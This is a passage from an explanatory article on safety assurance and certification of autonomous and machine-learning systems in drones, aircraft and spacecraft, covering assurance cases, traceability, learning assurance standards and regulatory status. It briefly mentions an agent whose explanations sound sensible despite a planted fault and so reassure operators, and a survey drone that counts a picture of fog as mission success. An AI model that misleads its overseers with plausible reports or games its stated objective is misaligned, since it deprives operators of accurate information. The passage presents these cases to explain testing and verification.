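| Full | Strong | Turn back |
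| Low | Calm | Turn back |
| Full | Calm | Continue |

In this case, filling the battery makes no difference while the wind is strong, but the low battery was still a real reason to turn back. Only the whole table shows that either condition alone is enough. If the drone also turned back with a full battery in calm air, neither condition would explain its decision, and engineers would have to look for another cause.

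This test needs a copy of the software and a record of its inputs, so it suits an investigation better than a conversation in flight. Engineers can also use it beforehand to learn how far to trust the agent's explanations. They can plant a known fault, such as a rule for following a path that wrongly takes priority over the rule for stopping at obstacles, and see whether people can find it from the agent's reports. If the reports still sound sensible despite the fault, they will reassure operators when the agent is choosing badly.

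## The assurance argument and its acceptance by regulators

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated environment. For example, a drone's makers might have a proof about its planner, a filter that turns it away from closed airspace, and a log of successful flights. Each supports a different claim about the drone, and the makers use the assurance case to show that together they support the main claim, that the drone will stay out of the closed airspace.

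Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, introduce the idea with a father who has to decide whether Tim, a college student, may drive his teenage son to a football game. The parts of such an argument are:

- A claim is a statement that the argument has to establish. The main claim is that Tim is a safe driver, and a smaller claim supporting it is that he has never had an accident.
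- Evidence is a record or observation that supports a claim, such as Tim's official driving record.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without establishing it, for instance that the official record lists every accident.
- A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. One of Tim's references might mention a minor accident that never reached the official record.

The father could also object that the case leaves out the condition of Tim's car. Tim might be an excellent driver with worn brakes.

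People who build an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to notice whatever supports it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, therefore asks them to search for defeaters, argue the opposite case and record how they answered each objection.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

"The drone is safe" is too vague to serve as a main claim. In December 2015, the FAA invited specialists from industry and government to a workshop that began a search for something more precise: a set of properties that would justify approving any product for use on an aircraft. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the result:

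- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what its stakeholders need and want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Intent requires that the written objective be the right one. The survey drone that counts a picture of fog as a success may satisfy correctness, because it does what its mission file requires, but not intent.

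To show that a system possesses intent, developers do not have to justify the assumption that stakeholders know enough to express what they want. They can state it, and then have to show only that the written description matches those wishes and the needs that the safety assessment identifies. So if everyone involved in Autoland had overlooked closed runways, the system could have possessed intent and still landed on one.

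Correctness has a similar gap, because "foreseeable" covers only known conditions. Holloway warns that developers more often underestimate the range of conditions than overestimate it. Schiaparelli's engineers underestimated it when they expected the sensor warning to last 15 milliseconds.

Holloway also stresses that his document is not official guidance, and that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient for approval.

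### A case for the closed zone

Suppose the survey drone's operator has to show that the chance of entering the closed zone is at most 0.1% per flight. The main claim could rest on five smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored boundary matches the real zone (intent) | The operator compares it with the official notice before take-off | The zone stays the same during the flight | The authorities enlarge the zone after take-off |
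| The planned route stays 100 metres outside the boundary (correctness) | A separate program checks the finished plan | The route and the boundary use the same coordinate system | They use different ones |
| The position estimate is accurate to 20 metres (correctness) | Test flights with a more accurate receiver | Satellite reception is as good as in the tests | A cliff near the zone reflects the signals |
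| A filter turns the drone back before it crosses the boundary (correctness) | A proof, and test flights towards an imaginary boundary | The position estimate is accurate to 20 metres, and the wind stays below a set speed | A stronger gust |
| Nothing else on the drone can steer it into the zone (innocuity) | A review of every function that can command a turn | The reviewers examined the version that flies | If the radio link fails, the autopilot bypasses the filter and flies straight home |

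The last defeater is typical of software bought from a supplier. The autopilot came with a return-to-home function that the mission doesn't require, and the shortest route home crosses the zone.

If all five claims hold, the drone stays out. If each fails on at most one flight in 5,000, the chance that any of them fails is at most five in 5,000, or 0.1%, whether or not the failures are independent. Showing a rate of one in 5,000 by flying alone would take 15,000 flights without a failure, so some of the claims have to rest on proofs or checks instead. Confidence also shrinks as claims are added, so 95% confidence in each of the five figures guarantees only 75% confidence that all five are right. Murugesan and colleagues argue that no single number can express confidence in an assurance case, and that people should consider the support for it, the arguments against it and the doubts that remain.

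The claim about position is the most open to doubt here, because the guidance and the filter both depend on it. Suppose the filter begins to turn the drone 60 metres from the boundary, and the turn takes up to 30 metres. With a position error of 20 metres, the drone still has 10 metres to spare. If reflections from the cliff raise the error to 40 metres, the drone could end up 10 metres inside the zone. This could happen even though the proof about the filter is valid, because its assumption about position would be false.

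Adding a second satellite receiver might not help, because the cliff could cause errors in both. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, gives a similar example about a drone that has to detect other aircraft. The argument depends on combined sensors providing redundancy, but combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies their shared errors.

The operator could instead start the turn 80 metres from the boundary, which again leaves 10 metres to spare. This resolves the defeater only if 40 metres is the worst error near the cliff, so somebody has to measure the error there.

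### The ArduCopter case

Murugesan and colleagues built a much fuller case for ArduCopter, a drone with open-source autopilot software. Their main claim is that the software is fit for purpose in its intended environment, where it flies surveillance missions without a pilot. They support this by arguing that the software has all three overarching properties, and they support that argument with smaller claims and, finally, evidence such as test results.

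The researchers recorded the object, property and environment in each statement. The environment matters because a position test in an open field supports a claim about open fields, not one about cliffs. They then translated the case into a logic program and used it to run several checks:

- Whether the main claim follows from the evidence, with no unanswered defeater.
- Whether any statements contradict each other, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks".
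- Whether each claim has all the support it needs. A claim about testing, for example, needs evidence that test cases cover every requirement, that the software passed them and that they exercised the structure of the code.
- Whether every item of one kind has a required property. This check found that nothing in the case established that the security assessment was complete.

In another example, the program reports that the main claim lacks support because nothing establishes innocuity. It also shows the reasoning behind this result, so an engineer can find the gap.

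These checks can save reviewers a lot of tedious work, but they test only how the statements fit together. If a tester records a failed test as a success, the reasoning is still valid, but the conclusion may be false. People also have to write the rules for which evidence is enough. The researchers report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases, but a count of the mistakes that the program found and human reviewers missed would be stronger evidence.

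The most doubtful step in the ArduCopter case is near the top, where it concludes that a system with the three overarching properties is fit for purpose. The case supports this step with a side-claim that people are exploring the properties as a way of complying with regulations. That is a reason to try the properties, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient.

### From a requirement to a line of code

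Aircraft makers have an established way to connect what they want a system to do with what they build. They use ARP4754B, guidelines from the standards body SAE International for developing aircraft and their systems, together with DO-178C, a standard for airborne software that the FAA and EASA accept. Engineers work out how each function could fail and how serious the result would be. They use this analysis to assign the software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Levels closer to A require more evidence.

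The engineers then divide the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for each system and its software, and programmers turn those into code. At each step, people record which requirement led to which part of the design. For the survey drone, the trace might run like this:

1. The drone must stay out of closed zones.
2. The filter must command a turn when the drone is less than 80 metres from a boundary.
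3. A line of code compares the distance with 80 and commands the turn.
4. One test places the drone at 79 metres and another at 81.

Engineers can follow the trace down from the requirements to find any that nobody has implemented, and up from the code to find code that doesn't trace to any requirement, such as the function that flies the drone straight home. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. If the only test were at 81 metres, the command to turn would never run, and the coverage measurement would show this.

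The trace helps to establish correctness and innocuity, but it can't show that the first requirement was right. The 737 MAX passed conventional certification with a version of MCAS that could keep lowering the nose while following its rule. DO-178C requires engineers to complete and document activities such as reviews and tests, but it doesn't measure safety directly.

### Where the trace breaks

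A neural network has no equivalent of the third step. Training produces thousands or millions of weights, and no single weight implements "turn at 80 metres". AIAA accepts that tracing requirements into an AI model and back "may be impossible". Engineers can still connect a requirement to the network as a whole, by testing the network or proving something about it. But they can't show that each weight serves a requirement, so they lose the usual way of finding behaviour that nobody asked for.

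Structural coverage also stops being useful. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The invented two-neuron network from earlier would reach 100% in one test and could still fail to alert the pilot.

The problem comes from learning rather than autonomy. Regulators have certified Autoland even though it chooses which airport to land at, and Garmin's engineers can explain every factor in that choice because they designed how the factors are weighted.

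Removing the pilot causes a separate difficulty, because conventional assurance often relies on a human taking control when an automatic function fails (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*). Autoland avoids much of this difficulty because its makers designed it for emergencies in which nobody else can fly. That justification doesn't apply to an uncrewed aircraft that makes routine flights, so its assurance case must show another way to handle such failures.

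### Assuring the learning

Regulators and manufacturers have responded to the break in traceability by extending the trace to the data and the training process. EASA calls this learning assurance. Developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it wasn't trained on.

Suppose a drone uses a neural network to recognise power lines in camera images. Its developers would specify the weather, light and backgrounds that the images must cover, and check that people labelled the images correctly. They would keep the test images separate from the training images. After training, they would check that the network performs as well on the drone's computer as it did on the computers used to train it.

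SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, are developing a joint standard for this process. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. According to their committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The model must stop learning before it enters service, and the standard won't apply to software at levels A or B.

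These limits exclude much of what engineers in this field are trying to build. InnoCube's controller and the agents that flew the X-62A were trained by reinforcement learning, which does not use a list of correct answers. EUROCAE plans a separate report on how the standard would need to change to cover reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises how developers build a model more than how the finished model behaves. The FAA wants measurements of the model itself, including its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The concern is reasonable because a team can follow a careful process and still produce a network that fails dangerously on some inputs. But measurements on a test set have little value if the set leaves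 out conditions the aircraft will meet, so a regulator needs evidence about both the development process and the finished model.

The FAA has tried its approach on a function that Collins Aerospace developed to recommend a cruising altitude to pilots. The function uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins described the network, the conditions in which it would operate, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that records how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

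Three authors describe this as a success, and one of them works for Collins. The function was also an easy case because it is at level D and the pilot can ignore its advice. Engineers can presumably also check the network against the calculation it replaces, but there is no such calculation for a network that learned to dogfight.

### Limiting the model or licensing it

Engineers can instead leave the network untraced and restrict what it can do. With runtime assurance, the claim that the drone stays out of the zone depends on the monitor, the decision logic and the backup, all of which engineers can trace in the conventional way. ASTM International, another standards body, published F3269, a standard practice for such designs, in 2017 and revised it in 2021.

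This approach works well for limits that people can write down in advance, but the monitor still needs reliable information. If the monitor uses a network's estimate of the distance to the power lines, the argument depends on the network again, and the developers need either learning assurance for the estimate or a separate sensor. A filter also can't support the claim that the drone will photograph its site.

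Regulators could also issue a graded licence, modelled on how people qualify as pilots. A drone's software might first pass tests and be allowed to fly over empty land in daylight. After enough flights without a violation, a regulator could allow it to fly at night, and later over towns. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, note that societies have certified human professionals since the guilds of the 12th century, which makes the comparison natural.

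The comparison is imperfect because people's skills usually carry over to nearby situations, whereas a network can pass at two distances and fail between them. An examiner who sees a student land well in several crosswinds can assume that the student will cope with similar ones, but a regulator can't assume the same of a network. A person also keeps the same licence while learning, but a retrained network may behave differently everywhere, so the regulator would have to decide how much of its record still counts. Establishing a very low failure rate would also still take an impractical number of flights.

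A graded licence is still attractive because it limits harm while evidence accumulates. The FAA's roadmap includes part of this idea, recommending a start with less critical functions and lower-risk operations such as experimental, uncrewed and cargo aircraft. But these steps are based on the type of use, whereas a true graded licence would depend on each system's record.

Architectural limits are the most practical choice for the closed zone now, because engineers can check them with methods regulators already accept. Learning assurance becomes necessary when a network supplies facts that the limits depend on. A licence could then determine where the drone may fly while its operator collects evidence about everything else.

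### What is in force in late 2026

Several of these documents are still proposals, and even the published ones differ in authority:

| Document | Status | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B and DO-178C | Published standards | Conventional development of aircraft systems and software |
| ASTM F3269 | Published standard practice | Runtime assurance |
| FAA Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | Published strategy, 2024 | Principles, without detailed certification rules |
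| EASA AI Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published guidance, March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works under their oversight |
| EASA AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Proposal, June 2026 | Further development of that guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, November 2025 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Learning assurance |

Regulators do not have to accept a published standard. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, in which an independent body decides whether a system complies with the regulations. A manufacturer that follows F3269 still has to persuade the regulator that doing so satisfies the rules for its aircraft.

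EASA's proposed rules respond to the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA would issue a second proposal in 2026 to build the general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, still described the first set of rules as a proposal.

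The same paper divides AI in aviation into four levels. At Level 0, the system gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions. At Level 1 it assists people, and at Level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight. At Level 3, which includes most of the vehicles in this field, it may operate with little or no human intervention. The March 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. For Level 3, EASA suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision. It also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", so a nominal supervisor would not resolve who is responsible at the lower levels either.

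Developers don't have to wait for all the proposals to become rules, because EASA can set special conditions for an individual project, much as the FAA uses issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first European approvals by the end of 2025. At first, EASA will accept only supervised learning, and nothing at levels A or B.

The joint standard is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Nothing has yet replaced the conventional trace for a learned function whose failure could be catastrophic.

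### Spacecraft without an airworthiness certificate

A robotic spacecraft needs no equivalent of an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. In the United States, the FAA licenses commercial launches and re-entries to protect the public, but the licence does not certify that a satellite's decision software works. The agency or company that flies the spacecraft normally makes that judgement. NASA applies additional requirements to spacecraft that carry people.

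This freedom helps explain why learned controllers have reached orbit before they have reached airliners. InnoCube's team retrained its network to stay within a new speed limit and flew the new version within weeks of the first test. After a change like that on a certified aircraft, the maker would have to work out which evidence still applied and might need to seek approval again.

But when the people who want a mission to fly also judge the evidence, nobody outside the project has to look for defeaters. On DART, an independent reviewer might have asked for evidence that the navigation software could tolerate the required velocity error, and found before launch that it couldn't. Experience from earlier missions also helps less than it does in aviation because, as AIAA notes, many exploration spacecraft are unique.

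A space agency can therefore benefit from writing an assurance case even when no regulator asks for one. The main claim might concern the scientific data instead of human safety, and the agency can accept more risk if only its own spacecraft is at stake. DART's collision with another satellite shows that a mission can also endanger other spacecraft. AIAA describes space as less regulated than aviation, and expects the cost of certification to become a more pressing issue as orbits grow more crowded.
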